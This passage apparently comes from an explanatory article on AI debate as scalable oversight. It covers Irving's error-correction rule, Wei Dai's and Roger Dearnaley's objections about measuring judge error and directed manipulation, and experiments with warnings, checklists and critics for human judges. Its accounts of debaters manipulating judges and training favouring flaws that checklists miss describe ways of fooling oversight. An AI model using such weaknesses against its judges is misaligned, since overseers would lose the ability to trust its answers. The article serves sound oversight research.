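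Bob can also abuse the rule. If Alice's claim is true, he can mark ten questions that the judge would answer correctly and give false answers. Alice then needs an argument that holds despite his ten false answers and the judge's eight mistakes. She loses if her claim depends on one marked question, but she can still win if it needs only a majority of 50 questions to be answered correctly, because 18 wrong answers leave 32 right ones. Irving concludes that, if both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

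Like a higher threshold, the rule therefore imposes a burden of proof, so it rejects some true answers that are hard to defend. But it doesn't require knowing which class of answers the judge gets wrong.

Bob's rule would have to cover far more possible questions than anyone could write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Cliff decides whether to mark each question as it comes up and is then reset, so that he can't adjust his choices to earlier answers. Overseers can check that Cliff stays within the limit by trying him on a sample of questions, without knowing the right answers. But Cliff has to work out his whole strategy before the debate starts, which might be very hard. Irving would like to build the rule up as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can raise overlapping questions.

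#### Dai's objection

In a comment on the proposal, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment. Such experiments are difficult because many of the relevant questions have no known answers, which is also an obstacle for audits.

Irving replied that overseers had roughly two options. They could sometimes estimate the judge's error rate by paying for better labels, as in an audit. Or they could ignore the judge's true error rate and raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted the second option "isn't amazing", but expected to need it in many safety settings.

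Under the second option, overseers give up the guarantee. If judges are wrong on 3% of questions and useful work stops when ε reaches 2%, overseers will set ε below 2%, and Bob won't be able to correct all the errors that matter. The overseers do learn how much protection they can have without stopping useful work.

Dai's other point may be harder to answer. He imagined a debate about whether a computer program ever stops running, with a judge who can answer that question for any program, and ε measured across all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs bear on the one in dispute, so Bob could mark all of them without coming near his limit, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge. Irving did not address this analogy in his reply. In the example above, Alice survived because the 50 relevant questions were 5% of the total. If those 50 were among a million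 questions, Bob's limit would be 10,000, and he could overrule every answer she needed.

#### Which questions to count

The choice of distribution for measuring ε is therefore crucial, and Irving leaves open how to make it. If ε is measured on the natural distribution, the judge could be wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters reach and still be within the limit.

Those questions count in full on the induced distribution, but people may be wrong about far more than 1% of them, which would make the assumption behind the protocol false. The distribution also depends on how the debaters play, and they will play differently once Bob can overrule the judge, so an ε measured before the rule takes effect may not hold afterwards.

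A single ε also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wrote that tired or rushed people tend to make fairly random mistakes, while manipulation produces directed and predictable ones. Repeating questions or using larger juries would address the random mistakes and leave Bob's allowance for the directed ones.

### Helping the judge directly

Many of these corrections would matter less if judges made fewer systematic mistakes. Warnings are the easiest aid to provide, but they made almost no difference to Cai and colleagues' model judges. In the detective debates, people who noticed the biased style were no better at finding the culprit.

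Asking judges to commit to their own answer first helped a lot in Zhou's experiments but only slightly in those of Cai and colleagues. It should work best on questions the judge can solve alone, but these are not the questions that most need scalable oversight.

Judges who relied on physical evidence did better than others in the necklace story but worse in the quarterback story, so it is unclear whether directing judges to physical evidence would help. Judges also chose what to rely on, and careful people may be both more likely to look for physical evidence and better at reasoning. A proper test would randomly assign some judges to consider physical evidence first, and would include stories where that evidence points to the culprit and stories where it misleads.

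A checklist would probably help catch the errors it covers but do little about the rest. Suppose an answer must pass five checks, and on each check the judge wrongly fails 5% of the answers that satisfy it. About 77% of correct answers pass all five. If a wrong answer violates one of the checks and the judge notices the violation 60% of the time, it passes 33% of the time. But a wrong answer whose flaw isn't on the list passes 77% of the time, as often as a correct one. Training would then favour those flaws, so overseers would have to keep extending the list.

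*Can we trust the judge* proposes training the attacking debater with known human biases in mind, so that it looks for flaws a person would miss. This could also show which checks belong on a checklist. AISI treats gentler aids as open research questions, including time to reflect, discussion before rating, and help from weaker AI systems. It asks whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically.

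An aid is most useful if it raises d', because the judge can then catch more falsehoods without rejecting more truths. A critic raised d' for some of the model judges that had to accept or reject a single answer, though in training it needed a word limit so that it didn't overwhelm the judge. Anyone who tests a checklist or a warning should report both error rates for each class of answer, because an aid that only makes judges more suspicious will seem to work on a set of mostly wrong answers.
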